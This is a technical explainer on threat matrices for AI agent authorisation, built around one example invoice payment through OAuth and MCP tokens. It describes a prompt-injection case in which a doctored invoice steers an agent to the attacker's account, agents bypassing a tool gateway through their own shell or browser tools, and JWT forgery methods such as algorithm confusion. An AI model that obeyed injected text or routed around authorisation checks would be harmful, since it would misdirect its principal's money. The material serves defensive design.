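# Threat matrices for AI agent authorisation: forgery, replay, scope inflation and impersonation compared

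## How an AI agent receives and uses authority

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions, such as searching a mailbox or paying an invoice, and other programs carry them out. Agent authorisation is the system that decides which of those actions are allowed. The agent acts on behalf of a person or organisation, called the *principal*. It presents a *credential*, or token, which is data showing what the agent may do and on whose authority. An *issuer* creates the token and a *verifier* checks it before allowing the action. The token's *scope* is the set of actions, resources, amounts and times it permits. A security reviewer uses a *threat matrix*, a table that lists each attack on such a system with its mitigation, the evidence for the mitigation and the risk that remains.

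Most of this vocabulary is older than language models. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), written for the OpenID Foundation, which sets standards for online sign-in, treats an agent that calls an outside service as one more client application. Practice is well behind the standards, though. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reports that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having their own identities, and that another 45.6% run them on shared API keys, which are fixed strings that unlock a service for anyone who sends them.

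### One payment

Ana runs a small business and owes $500 to a supplier, Northside Paper. She forwards the invoice to her assistant agent and asks it to pay. The assistant extracts the payee, account and amount from the invoice and shows Ana the payment, which she approves. It then delegates the payment to a payments sub-agent, which calls a payment tool, an ordinary program that sends instructions to Ana's bank. Ana is the principal, and the sequence from her through the assistant to the sub-agent is the *delegation chain*. The payment tool is the verifier, the last component that checks the payment against what Ana approved.

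*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) uses *grant* for a user's delegation of part of their authority to an agent under stated conditions, and *approval* for someone's explicit confirmation of a sensitive operation. Ana gave a loosely worded grant when she told the assistant to "pay this invoice", and an approval when she clicked on "$500 to Northside Paper". Between those two steps, the assistant read the invoice and could have misread it.

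Two protocols connect the parts. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common way for an AI application to reach tools and data. A program called an MCP server offers functions that the model can call, along with read-only material such as files. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025, connects independent agents. Each agent publishes an Agent Card that describes its skills, how to reach it and what security it requires, and other agents use the card to find it and give it tasks. *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem* (Jones and Blount, 2026) gives the example of a restaurant manager's agent that negotiates with suppliers' agents over A2A and reads the restaurant's own stock list over MCP. In Ana's case, the sub-agent reaches the payment tool over MCP. If another company runs the sub-agent, the assistant would reach it over A2A, but if the sub-agent is just another process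 inside the assistant's software, there may be no protocol between them.

### From Ana's approval to a token

The token comes from OAuth, a family of standards that lets a person give a program, called the *client*, limited access to an account held elsewhere without sharing the password. OAuth separates two roles: the *authorisation server*, which interacts with the person and issues tokens, and the *resource server*, which holds what the client needs to use and accepts tokens. Under the current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the MCP server acts as the resource server and the agent's software is the client.

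The payment then goes like this:

1. The assistant's software contacts the payment tool without a token. The tool refuses, with the web's status code 401, and points to a document that lists the authorisation server responsible for it.
2. The software opens Ana's browser at that server. Ana signs in, sees the payment and approves it.
3. The server sends the browser back with a one-time code, which the software swaps for a token. The swap also requires a secret that the software generated before it opened the browser, so intercepting the code alone gains a thief nothing.
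4. The assistant's software presents its token to the authorisation server and gets back a second, narrower one for the sub-agent. OAuth has an extension for this, token exchange.
5. The sub-agent calls the payment tool and attaches the second token to the request.

Steps 1 to 3 and step 5 follow the MCP specification. Whoever built Ana's system had to add step 4, because token exchange is not among the standards on which the specification builds. Authorisation is also optional in MCP, and a tool that runs on the user's machine and communicates with the agent through standard input and output takes its credentials from the local environment instead. A reviewer can therefore infer little about what a tool checks from the fact that it uses MCP.

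### The token, field by field

Ana's token is a JSON Web Token (JWT). As IETF's *JSON Web Token (JWT)* defines it (the IETF is the body that publishes the internet's technical standards), a JWT is a compact way to pass *claims*, meaning named statements, between two parties. These are the claims in the sub-agent's token, with short names where a real token would have web addresses:

```json
{
  "iss": "ana-authorisation-server",
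  "sub": "ana",
  "act": {
    "sub": "payments-sub-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "assistant-agent" }
  },
  "aud": "payment-tool",
  "authorization_details": [{
    "type": "payment_initiation",
    "actions": ["initiate"],
    "instructedAmount": { "currency": "USD", "amount": "500.00" },
    "creditorName": "Northside Paper",
    "creditorAccount": { "number": "000123456" }
  }],
  "exp": 1796637900,
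  "jti": "pay-7f3c91ab"
}
```

| Field | Content | The payment tool's check |
|---|---|---|
| `iss` | Issuer: the authorisation server that created the token | Does the tool trust this server? |
| `sub` | Principal: Ana | Whose money is it? |
| `act` | Acting agent: the sub-agent, with the assistant nested inside as the earlier link | May this agent make payments? |
| `aud` | Audience: the intended recipient | Is it this tool? |
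| `authorization_details` | Scope: one payment, with amount, payee and account | Does the request match? |
| `exp` | Expiry, in seconds since the start of 1970; here 10:05 UTC on 7 December 2026 | Is it still earlier than that? |
| `jti` | Identifier, unique to this token | Has the tool already acted on it? |
| signature | A value computed over everything above, attached at the end | Does it verify under the issuer's key? |

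The scope field is unusually strict. It follows IETF's *RFC 9396*, which gives the example of a transfer of €123.50 to "Merchant A" at a specific account. Scopes are much more often short labels, such as `files:read` and `files:write` in the MCP specification, and Zhou and Zhang describe the scopes in both MCP and A2A as coarse-grained. If Ana's token had carried only a label like `payments:write`, the sub-agent could have paid anyone any amount until 10:05. Even with the strict scope, the $500 limit takes effect only if the tool's developers wrote code to compare the amount in the request with the amount in the token.

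The `act` field holds the delegation chain. Otsuka and colleagues give the rule that each step in the chain must narrow the permitted actions, which engineers call *attenuation*. For example, the assistant's token allowed it to initiate the payment, look up its status and cancel it, while the sub-agent's token allows it only to initiate the payment. How the field should name an agent is still an open question. NCCoE, a US government cybersecurity centre, asks in its concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) whether an agent's identity data should be fixed or last only as long as a task, and how organisations should issue, update and revoke agents' keys.

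That leaves the signature. In its usual form a JWT is three strings joined by dots: a header that gives the algorithm, the claims, and the value computed over both. Anyone who gets hold of the token can read the claims, since signing does not hide them. Changing 500.00 to 5000.00 would break the match. There are two common ways to compute the value:

- For a *digital signature*, the issuer uses a private key that only it holds. Anyone with the matching public key can check the result, but cannot produce a new one.
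- For an *HMAC*, a shared-secret authentication code, the issuer and the verifier hold the same secret key. The issuer runs the key and the token's contents through a hash function to get a short code, and the verifier repeats the computation and compares.

An HMAC is quicker and simpler to set up, but any party that can check a token can also make one. If Ana's token used an HMAC, someone who broke into the payment tool could forge permission for any payment in her name and present it to any other verifier that shares the key. The sample token in the MCP specification begins with characters that decode to "HS256", the label for one kind of HMAC. Engineers do copy examples like this, though it isn't meant as a recommendation.

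### The check

The sub-agent's request reaches the payment tool with the token in a header. The tool verifies the signature first, because it can't trust the other fields until it has done so. It then checks the issuer, the audience and the expiry time. If any of these checks fails, the specification has the tool respond with a 401. A genuine token with too little scope should instead get a 403 that includes the scope needed, so that the client can request it. If everything passes, the tool records the identifier and instructs the bank.

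Ana's token is valid only for its audience, the payment tool, so the tool has to use its own credential at the bank. South noted in October 2025 that MCP had not fully standardised how a server authenticates to the platforms behind it. The bank may see only that the payment tool made the request, not that Ana approved it or that either agent was involved.

The check also doesn't verify who is holding the token. The `act` field names the sub-agent but doesn't prove that the sub-agent sent the request. Ana's token is a *bearer token*, which works for whoever has it. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US standards agency, points out that people often leave such tokens unprotected in configuration files and logs. In September, NIST (2026) published final guidelines on keeping tokens away from attackers. A *sender-constrained* token removes much of this risk because it works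 only for a party that proves it has a particular key.

### What changes when a language model holds the credential

Companies have given software credentials for decades. A billing script could hold Ana's token, with the same fields and the same checks as when an AI agent holds it. The difference is that a model's output, rather than a script's fixed code, determines when the agent uses the token.

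In a billing script, the code fixes the sequence of calls and processes an invoice as data. According to Zhou and Zhang, an agent builds its control flow at runtime from text that mixes instructions with outside observations. South notes that a button click is a clear and auditable signal of what the user wants, while a scanned invoice with a voice command leaves the agent to work out what the user has authorised. In *prompt injection*, an attacker exploits this by placing text where an agent will read it, worded so that the model follows it as an instruction.

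Suppose the invoice contains an instruction in small print to use a new bank account. If this misleads the sub-agent after Ana has approved the payment, the tool rejects the request because its account differs from the one in the token's scope. If it misleads the assistant before she approves, the attacker's account number appears on her screen, she clicks to approve it, and the authorisation server signs a token for the wrong account. Every field then passes the tool's checks, so the only remaining defence is Ana reading the account number. NIST warns that people who get too many approval requests learn to click "allow" by reflex.

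An agent may create sub-agents in the middle of a task, whereas the developers of a billing script know its components before they deploy it. Otsuka and colleagues found no deployed standard for verifying a delegation chain of several steps. A sub-agent can also carry on after its parent has changed the plan. If Ana changes her mind at 10:02 and the assistant drops the task, the sub-agent's token still works until 10:05 unless someone built a way to revoke it.

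Agents also retry and replan. If a payment goes through but the reply gets lost, ordinary payment software repeats the request under the same reference number so that the bank can spot the duplicate. An agent might do the same, but it might also reword the request, try a different tool or obtain a fresh token with a new identifier, and then the second payment looks like a new one. NIST describes agents probing several paths to a goal in ways that are hard to predict, and warns that an agent may even pick up credentials that somebody left unsecured.

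Some repeated calls are now part of normal operation. In the July 2026 version of MCP, described in the maintainers' release post, Model Context Protocol (2026), a tool that needs the user's confirmation during a call returns a request for input, and the client resends the original call with the user's answer attached. The same release removed sessions from the protocol, so any copy of a server can take any request without shared storage. This makes servers easier to run, but a payment tool that must pay only once needs a record that all its copies can read, and its developers have to supply that themselves.

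How much of this is new is disputed. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, argues that agents need established OAuth practice, applied consistently, and that long-running tasks and requests for extra permission have been familiar for years. Otsuka and colleagues hold that extending identity systems designed for humans cannot produce adequate ones for agents. For a payment like Ana's, Tabata's argument is stronger. Every field in her token comes from an existing standard, and South judges that OAuth works well inside a single organisation's systems while the user is present. The case for something new gets stronger with each extra agent in the chain and each company boundary the chain crosses. The doctored invoice remains a problem under either approach, because a better token format would not have helped Ana.

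### An empty matrix

A threat matrix for Ana's payment needs a row for each way the payment could go wrong. Someone might create a token without an authorised issuer (forgery), reuse a genuine one (replay), extend a token's permissions beyond what Ana granted (scope inflation), or pose as Ana, an agent or the tool (impersonation). The doctored invoice needs a fifth row because the token is valid but the payment is still wrong.

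| Attack | Mitigation | Evidence for the mitigation | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgery | | | |
| Replay | | | |
| Scope inflation | | | |
| Impersonation | | | |
| Misuse of a valid credential | | | |

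## Drawing the boundary and choosing the rows and columns

Nobody can fill in that matrix yet, because the entries depend on who the attacker is. An attacker who has stolen the authorisation server's signing key can forge any payment in Ana's name, while one who can only send her email can't forge anything but may still receive a payment. A *threat model* defines which attackers the system has to withstand. Building one takes five steps: listing the assets, marking the trust boundaries, stating what the attacker can do, stating what the analysis excludes, and deriving the rows and columns from the answers.

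OAuth has followed this pattern since at least 2013, when the IETF published RFC 6819, a threat model that pairs threats with countermeasures. RFC 9700, which updated the advice in January 2025, describes the attackers it assumes, including one who already has a token. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that OAuth's proven guarantees hold only under a precise attacker model and careful separation of roles. Ana's system adds a language model that decides when to use the token, so its designer has to work through the steps again.

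### Assets

The first asset is Ana's money, both the $500 and the rest of her balance. An attacker would also want the authorisation server's signing key, the two tokens, and the payment tool's own credential at the bank, because they lead to the money. Some records matter too: Ana's approval, the list of token identifiers the tool has already acted on, and the logs that link the payment to her.

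Published asset lists differ a good deal. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) describes a system that checks each agent request against everything the agents have done so far in the session. Its asset list covers company data, outgoing channels such as email, the audit trail, and actions with irreversible effects, such as transfers. *HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026) proposes Human Delegation Provenance, a token that records a person's authorisation and then each *hop*, or hand-over from one agent to the next. Its three assets are all properties of the token: the authorisation is intact, the list of hops is accurate, and nobody can reuse the token in another session or after it expires.

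The doctored invoice harms none of Dalugoda's three assets. Ana did approve the payment, the hops are accurate and nobody reused anything, yet her money went to the wrong account. HDP is meant as a record, and Dalugoda leaves it to the application to judge whether an action makes sense. But a reviewer who copied that asset list into Ana's matrix would leave out the fifth row.

### Trust boundaries

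A trust boundary is a place where data passes from something one party controls to something another party controls. Ana's payment crosses six:

- The invoice reaches the assistant from outside.
- Ana's browser sends her approval to the authorisation server.
- The assistant's software asks the same server for a narrower token.
- The assistant hands the task and the token to the sub-agent.
- The sub-agent calls the payment tool.
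- The payment tool instructs the bank.

There is a seventh inside each agent, between the language model and the software around it. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, assume that an attacker may control everything a model outputs, and ask whether the agent is still limited to what someone delegated to it. Muruaga draws the line in the same place. An instruction such as "always ask before deleting" is text that the model may ignore, so it doesn't count as a control. In Ana's system, a prompt telling the assistant never to pay more than $500 is on the untrusted side, while the code in the payment tool that compares two amounts is on the trusted side.

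*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) offers a practical test for which side of the boundary a component is on. Its gateway, which checks tool calls, runs on infrastructure for which the agent has no credentials. In trials with two agent runtimes, Kodathala left the runtimes' own shell, file and web tools switched on, and the model used those to perform the sensitive action without going through the gateway. Ana could have the same problem if her assistant can also control a browser in which she is signed in to her bank, because it could then pay people without any token. This step should therefore end with a list of every route to the bank, including unintended ones.

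In Muruaga's threat model, an adversary may take over a tool server completely, which is tolerable because a separate gateway runs the checks. Ana's payment tool does its own checking, so anyone who takes over the tool also controls the check. The designer of her system can move the check elsewhere or assume that nobody will take over the tool. The assumption takes less work, and it belongs on the list of exclusions.

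### What the adversary can do

Dalugoda gives the attacker five abilities, labelled A1 to A5: planting text where an agent will read it, intercepting and reading tokens, replaying them in other sessions, forging or modifying them, and inserting fabricated hops. Muruaga adds two that are relevant to agents: watching which actions succeed to find the limits of a token's scope, and maintaining influence for a whole session.

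Many protocol analyses start from the Dolev–Yao model, in which the adversary controls the network and can intercept, modify, replay and inject messages. *AgentRFC* (2026) gives this adversary three more abilities for systems built on language models: prompt injection, overstating what a tool or agent can do, and passing on more authority than it received.

*A2ABREAK* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) takes nearly the opposite approach to studying the A2A protocol. Its adversary authenticates properly, sends only valid messages, follows recommendations as well as requirements, and switches on every optional safeguard. It can be the agent that hands out a task, the one that receives it, or one in the middle. Any attack that still works exploits a flaw in the protocol's design, which every correct implementation inherits. One of the eleven found lets a legitimate client add a task to another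 client's conversation just by supplying that conversation's identifier.

Modelling one adversary does not cover the other. Encrypting the connection defeats most of what a network attacker can do but has no effect on a dishonest participant. Lotfi and colleagues leave network attackers out entirely. If another company runs Ana's sub-agent, she needs to model both adversaries, because that company could have a real identity, a valid signature and a false description of its skills.

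A reasonable adversary for Ana's payment can do the following:

- send her an invoice, or put other text where the assistant will read it;
- copy a token from a log or a connection and present it;
- control one agent in the chain completely, most likely the sub-agent;
- take part legitimately, with an account at the authorisation server, a published Agent Card or a tool of their own;
- see which requests the payment tool refuses, and try again.

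Each ability should lead to at least one row, or to a stated reason why it doesn't. In HDP, intercepting and reading tokens leads to none of Dalugoda's four attack scenarios, because HDP signs tokens but doesn't encrypt them and makes no promise of confidentiality. Surapani and colleagues' adversaries include a network attacker who replays calls, but replay isn't one of the six threats they put in scope. A reviewer who found a gap like that in Ana's model should ask whether the designer dealt with replay somewhere else or forgot it.

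### What to exclude

Every threat model has to exclude something, since no design survives an attacker who can do everything. Three exclusions come up repeatedly.

Dalugoda treats theft of the issuer's private key as an operational security problem and leaves it out of the protocol's model.

**Dishonest verifiers.** *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) proposes the Agent Identity Protocol, in which each agent adds a signed block to a token and can only narrow its authority. It assumes that the verifier is trustworthy and runs every check. In Ana's case, developers could break that assumption without malice by forgetting to make the payment tool compare the amounts.

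HDP ties each token to a session identifier that the issuer and the agents' software agree on beforehand through a separate set-up channel. Dalugoda assumes that ordinary transport security protects that exchange. An attacker who could choose the identifier could make an old token match a new session.

Excluding some attackers from the threat model can leave a row of the matrix with almost nothing to assess. Dalugoda's attacker can try to forge tokens and fabricate hops, so a matrix for HDP would have a row for each. The model excludes attackers who have the issuer's private key or can break the signature scheme. The security analysis then shows that nobody can produce a valid signature without the key, so the only attacks left in either row are those that exploit bugs in the verifier's code. Both rows would read "prevented" even if the issuer's key were publicly available.

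HDP's first version makes this exclusion unusually large, because the issuer's key signs the hops as well as the original authorisation. An attacker who stole that key could forge both Ana's approval and every hand-over after it. Dalugoda acknowledges that a hop's signature shows only that the issuer recorded the hop, not that the named agent made it, and plans separate keys for agents in the next version. A reviewer who accepted "prevented" would miss two risks in the current version. If Ana's two agents sign their own hops, their machines also hold copies of the issuer's key. If they ask the issuer to sign, a compromised sub-agent can request a signature on a false hop without stealing the key.

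The remedy is to keep the row and state the exclusion in it, along with who is responsible for making it true. Ana's row might read, "Anyone with the signing key can forge any payment; the authorisation server's operator keeps the key in a hardware module." *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) similarly assumes that its adversary can act only through routes on a registered list. It calls this an explicit premise and relies on an audit of the list to establish it.

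Unwritten exclusions are harder to deal with. *Binding Biometrics with AI Agent Identifiers for Delegation of Authority* (Benjamin, Jain and Nandakumar, 2026) combines a delegation token with data from the user's face, so that a service can recover the agent's identity and scope only by matching the user's stored face data. The paper's threat model lists no exclusions, and a rigorous security analysis is left to future work. The only encryption keys used to make a token are public, so someone with a close enough copy of Ana's face data, plus the personal key that scrambles it, could make a token that passes. The experiments assume that an attacker has stolen the personal key. The design therefore relies on nobody else having usable data from Ana's face, though there are probably photographs of her online.

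### Deriving the rows: STRIDE

After the first four steps, the designer asks what each ability could achieve at each boundary. A checklist helps, and the best known is STRIDE, which stands for six kinds of threat. Microsoft's memo *The Threats To Our Products* introduced STRIDE and recommended that all the company's product teams use it at the design stage. A Microsoft chart matches each kind of threat to the security property it violates.

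| STRIDE threat | Property violated | Example in Ana's payment | Row in her matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | A stranger's agent passes as the payments sub-agent | Impersonation; forgery of a new token |
| Tampering | Integrity | Someone changes 500.00 to 5000.00 in the token | Forgery by alteration |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | Ana denies that she approved the payment | None |
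| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | A log exposes her token | None |
| Denial of service | Availability | A flood of requests stops the payment tool | None |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | The sub-agent obtains a token that also lets it cancel payments | Scope inflation |

Impersonation and scope inflation fit well. Forgery falls under one of two letters, depending on whether the attacker makes a token from nothing or alters a real one. Replay isn't in the table.

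Suppose the sub-agent sends its token twice and the payment tool pays twice. This isn't spoofing, because nobody pretended to be anyone else, or tampering, because the token is unchanged. It is also hard to call it elevation of privilege, because the sub-agent had permission to make exactly this payment. Microsoft's *The STRIDE Threat Model* comes closest to covering replay when it counts using another user's login details as spoofing. That includes a thief who replays Ana's token, but not the sub-agent to which the server issued it.

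The misfit matters because engineers use the STRIDE letters to find mitigations, and each category has its own set, according to Microsoft's *threat modeling again stride* (2007). An engineer who files replay under spoofing will look for stronger authentication, but the sub-agent will pass the stronger check both times. Ana needs a record of which tokens the tool has already used. Lotfi and colleagues had the same problem when they sorted their A2A findings by STRIDE. In one finding, a compromised agent in the middle of a chain can keep credentials and replay them later, and they had to label this spoofing and information disclosure.

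Misuse of a valid credential is also awkward to classify, because the letter depends on whose privileges one considers. The person who doctored the invoice could only send email and can now move Ana's money, which looks like elevation of privilege, but the assistant has gained no privileges. Security engineers call the assistant a *confused deputy*, meaning a party that an attacker induces to use its legitimate authority for the attacker's own purpose.

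Leaving three letters without a row limits the matrix's scope. Four of the eleven A2A flaws involve only information disclosure or denial of service, so a matrix built on Ana's five rows would have no place for them. That is acceptable for a matrix about attacks on credentials, provided its author states the limit. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) uses the broader groups of authentication and access control, supply chain, and operational reliability. Replay would fit in the first group, but so would nearly everything else in Ana's matrix, and a group that wide gives little help in choosing a mitigation.

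### The four attacks in published proposals

If STRIDE is an imperfect source of rows, another source is the attacks that designers of these systems repeatedly name. The table uses each proposal's own terms where they exist.

| Proposal | Forgery | Replay | Scope inflation | Impersonation | Excluded or assumed away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HDP (Dalugoda) | Forged token; fabricated hop | Replayed token from a prior session | False scope, as part of forgery | False human principal, as part of forgery | Stolen issuer key; broken cryptography; tampering with the set-up channel |
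| AIP (Prakash) | Only in the attack tests | Replay attacker | Scope widening | Compromised identity host | Dishonest verifier; stolen agent key; misuse within scope |
| Broker (Dantuluri and Sundi) | Only in the attack tests | Token theft and replay | Privilege escalation; over-broad sub-agent | Not named | Broken cryptography; compromised infrastructure; false workload identity |
| Biometric binding (Benjamin and colleagues) | Tampering; fabricated identity | Instance spoofing | Altered scope, as part of tampering | Identity spoofing | None listed |
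| A2A analysis (Lotfi and colleagues) | Not named | Only as a consequence of identity loss | Authorisation scope amplification | Multi-hop identity loss | Network attackers; faulty implementations; broken cryptography |
| Session checks (Muruaga) | Excluded | Excluded across sessions | Delegated-scope expansion | Not named | Forged signatures; action across sessions; compromised policy or key systems |
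| Gateway (Kodathala) | Forgery of user identity | Replay of captured messages | Nearest is an agent rewriting its own policy | Session hijack | Disclosed user keys; compromised gateway; tools that bypass it |

Some form of scope inflation appears in all seven, which is unsurprising because most of these systems exist to limit delegation. Prakash, and Dantuluri and Sundi, attack their own designs with forged tokens but don't name forgery in their threat models, and Muruaga rules it out by assumption. Designers probably rely on the signature scheme to prevent forgery and assume that it works. That is reasonable for the mathematics, but an attacker could still forge Ana's token by using a leaked key or exploiting a verifier that accepts the wrong algorithm, so her matrix keeps the forgery row.

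Replay has the opposite problem, since five proposals name it but each means something different. For Dalugoda it is using a token in another session. For Prakash it is reusing a captured token, which the protocol stops only once the token has expired. For Dantuluri and Sundi it is a thief using the token from another machine. For Kodathala it is sending the same signed message again, and for Benjamin and colleagues it is applying a real token to a different delegation. Ana's double payment takes place in the same session, before 10:05, from the right machine and under the right delegation, so only Kodathala's meaning covers it. A reviewer who reads that a proposal "protects against replay" should therefore ask which kind of replay it means.

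It is safer to define each row by a condition that someone could test. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) does this for impersonation with two conditions that must both be true: a proof of identity passes verification, and the identity belongs to someone other than the agent that presented it. Ana's rows can follow the same model:

| Row | The attack has succeeded when |
|---|---|
| Forgery | The payment tool accepts a token that the authorisation server never issued |
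| Replay | One approval from Ana produces a second payment, or her token works somewhere it shouldn't |
| Scope inflation | An agent gains an action, amount, payee or period that nobody granted it |
| Impersonation | Any party accepts another as someone they are not |
| Misuse of a valid credential | The tool accepts a genuine token, within its scope, for a payment Ana did not intend |

Some attacks still meet two conditions. A token altered to read $5,000 is one the server never issued, and it also carries more authority than Ana gave. *Threat Trees* (Shostack, 2014) keeps to first-order threats because an attacker who fully controls a machine can go on to do almost anything. Ana's matrix can use a similar rule and classify each attack by the first check that should have stopped it. For the altered token, that is the signature check, so the attack goes under forgery. Scope inflation then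 covers authority an agent gains through tokens with genuine signatures, for example by exchanging one token for another that is too broad.

### Choosing the columns

Dantuluri and Sundi list four threats: a confused deputy (T1), token theft and replay (T2), privilege escalation through prompt injection (T3), and a compromised sub-agent (T4). They also set out eight requirements, R1 to R8, and note which threats each one addresses. Short-lived tokens (R4), for example, address T2 and T3.

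This format makes dependencies easy to see. Enforcement outside the model (R8) addresses all four threats, so a system that gets it wrong is exposed to all of them. The format can also show that two rows overlap. Audit and R8 apply to every threat, but the other defences against the confused deputy and the compromised sub-agent are the same three requirements: a traceable chain of authority, narrowing at each step, and revocation. The format can't show how much of a threat remains once a system meets the requirements. The doctored invoice passes all three requirements because Ana's own approval names the wrong account.

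Prakash's columns do show it. For each of seven adversaries, the table separates what AIP prevents, what it detects and what it doesn't address:

| Adversary | Prevented | Detected | Not addressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that widens its scope | By policy checks on every block of the token | – | Misuse within scope |
| Hijacked host of an agent's identity document | – | By a signature mismatch | Stolen agent key |
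| Replay attacker | After the token expires | – | Before it expires |
| Dishonest verifier | – | By conformance tests | Skipped checks |
| Agent that reports false results | – | A signature shows who made the claim | Invented results |
| Colluding agents | – | By the audit trail | Collusion within scope |
| Attacker who overloads the verifier with complex rules | By limits on the rules | By a cap on evaluation steps | New ways to exploit the evaluation |

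Four of the seven rows have nothing under "prevented", which a single mitigation column would have hidden. Leaving those cells empty is unusually candid for a designer describing their own protocol.

The "detected" column mixes different kinds of detection, so it needs the most careful reading. Conformance tests find a faulty verifier before anyone relies on it. An audit trail helps investigators after the event, when Ana's money may be beyond recovery. The signature mismatch relies on the agent signing its own identity document. Prakash argues that a forged document will fail the signature check unless the attacker has the agent's private key. But an attacker who controls the host could replace the public key in the document and sign it again with their own key. A verifier would notice this only if it already knew the old key, a condition the table leaves out. Each "detected" entry should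 therefore specify who notices, when, and what they need to know beforehand.

Ana's matrix can keep its four columns if each mitigation carries a label, "prevents" or "detects", and whatever the design doesn't address goes under residual risk together with the exclusions. Her replay row might start like this, with the evidence still to come:

| Attack | Mitigation | Evidence for the mitigation | Residual risk |
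|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Prevents: the token expires at 10:05, and the tool refuses an identifier it has already used. Detects: Ana sees a second $500 on her bank statement, perhaps days later. | | An agent that retries with a fresh token can still pay twice. Assumes that all copies of the tool share one record of used identifiers; the tool's operator is responsible for this. |

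## Forgery: credentials no authorised issuer made

An attacker can type out a token in Ana's name in a minute, because every field in it is readable text. Only the value at the end is hard to forge. To reject a fake, the payment tool has to run the right algorithm with the right key over the right bytes and check whether the result matches. If it gets the algorithm, the key or the bytes wrong, it can accept a forged token even if the cryptography is unbroken.

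### What the payment tool has to check

A JWT's header names the signing algorithm, and an attacker who forges a token can choose what the header says. Suppose Ana's server signs with RSA, an older public-key method, and the tool passes each token to a library along with the server's public key. If the library takes the algorithm from the header, the attacker can write "HS256" there and compute an HMAC using the public key as the secret. The library computes the same HMAC with the same key and accepts the token. Because the public key is available to everyone, anyone could forge Ana's approval this way. Some early libraries also accepted the label "none", which means the token has no signature. Developers prevent both attacks by fixing the expected algorithm in the tool's code and rejecting tokens that name any other.

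The header can also name a key, and the JWT family of standards lets it carry one. A tool that checks the signature with a key supplied in the token will accept a forgery, because the attacker can supply their own key. The tool should instead look up the named key in a list it already holds for Ana's authorisation server. In AIP, a short-lived agent's identifier can be its public key. This is convenient for a sub-agent that exists for one task, but anyone can generate such an identifier, so the signature at the top of the chain has to come from a key the tool already trusts.

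Then there are the bytes. A JWT signature covers the encoded header and claims exactly as sent, so the tool checks the string it received before decoding it. HDP instead signs JSON, a text format that allows many spellings of the same data. These two lines mean the same thing to a program:

```json
{"max_hops": 2, "intent": "pay $500 to Northside Paper"}
{"intent":"pay $500 to Northside Paper","max_hops":2}
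```

The same JSON data can be written in different ways, and a signature over one version fails on another. HDP avoids this by signing *canonical* JSON, a single agreed format with sorted fields, no extra spaces and numbers in a standard form.

Canonical JSON can be vulnerable to repeated field names. An attacker could add a second `intent` field containing $5,000 to a genuine token. If the tool checks the signature with one JSON parser and acts on the output of another, the first may keep the original field and the second the new one. The signature check then passes, and the tool acts on the attacker's text. A verifier can prevent this by rejecting any token with a repeated field name.

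### HDP's root signature

Dalugoda calls the signature on the person's original authorisation the root signature. The issuer makes it in four steps:

1. It builds the token without a signature: a header with the identifier, times and session, then the principal, the scope and an empty list of hops.
2. It writes this out as canonical JSON.
3. It signs those bytes with its private key, using Ed25519, a fast signature scheme with 32-byte public keys and 64-byte signatures.
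4. It encodes the result as text and attaches it.

When the token reaches Ana's payment tool, the list has a hop for the assistant and another for the sub-agent, each with its own signature. To check the root signature, the tool has to remove the signature field, empty the list again and rewrite the rest as canonical JSON. A tool that checked the signature against the token as it arrived would reject every delegated payment, and a developer in a hurry might respond by switching the check off.

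The signature field also holds the key and algorithm names, so the root signature covers neither. An attacker can change the algorithm name without invalidating the signature. This is harmless in version 0.1, because Ed25519 is the only algorithm and the verifier can ignore the name. It would matter if a later version allowed a second algorithm.

Dalugoda's verifier checks the version and expiry time before the root signature, whereas Ana's payment tool checks the signature first. Either order is safe if failing any check rejects the token. If an attacker extends the expiry time, the token passes the expiry check but fails the signature check.

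Dalugoda's argument against forgery relies on a property called *existential unforgeability under chosen-message attack*. Cryptographers define it with a game in which the attacker has the public key and can ask the signer to sign any messages, choosing each one after seeing the earlier signatures. The attacker wins by producing a valid signature on any message the signer never signed, even a meaningless one. A signature scheme has the property if no attacker with feasible computing power has more than a negligible chance of winning. Under such a scheme, an attacker who has collected a thousand of Ana's genuine $500 approvals still has only a negligible chance of forging one for $5,000.

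The proof for Ed25519 assumes that nobody can feasibly solve the discrete logarithm problem on its elliptic curve, which would let them derive the private key from the public one. It also treats the hash function's outputs as random. In the security game, the attacker doesn't have the private key, and anything the signer agreed to sign doesn't count as a forgery. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover stolen keys, deceived issuers or a weakened curve, which make up most of the remaining risk.

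### Who else can make a token

Macaroons, an older token format that lets holders add restrictions, are secured with HMACs. Prakash objects to them because anyone who can check an HMAC can also forge one.

The objection matters little when the issuer and the verifier are the same program. A company might run one broker that issues tokens to its own agents and checks them when the agents present them. Nobody else has the key, and the broker can already issue any token it could forge. Prakash accepts macaroons for a similar case, a single organisation or system in which everyone trusts all the verifiers.

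The objection is decisive across organisations. Suppose another company runs the sub-agent. To check Ana's token before taking the task, that company needs the HMAC key, which also lets it forge an approval for $5,000 that the payment tool will accept. Ana could not prove afterwards who wrote the approval, since the server, the other company and the payment tool could each have produced it.

A designer could give each verifier its own HMAC key, shared only with the issuer. A malicious payment tool could then forge tokens only for itself, which would gain it little because it already controls which tokens it accepts. But the sub-agent could no longer check a token meant for the payment tool, and the issuer would have to agree on a key with every verifier in advance. Agreeing on keys in advance is workable for a company with five internal tools, but much less so for agents that find each other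 through published Agent Cards.

HDP uses public-key signatures, but version 0.1 loses part of their advantage because agents must either share the issuer's key or have the issuer sign their hops.

Agents that share the key can forge Ana's approval as well as hops, so it matters how the key is stored. Dalugoda requires implementations to keep it in a secrets manager, a hardware security module or an equivalent. This stops an intruder from copying the key out of a configuration file, but a compromised agent that has permission to use the module can still request signatures from it.

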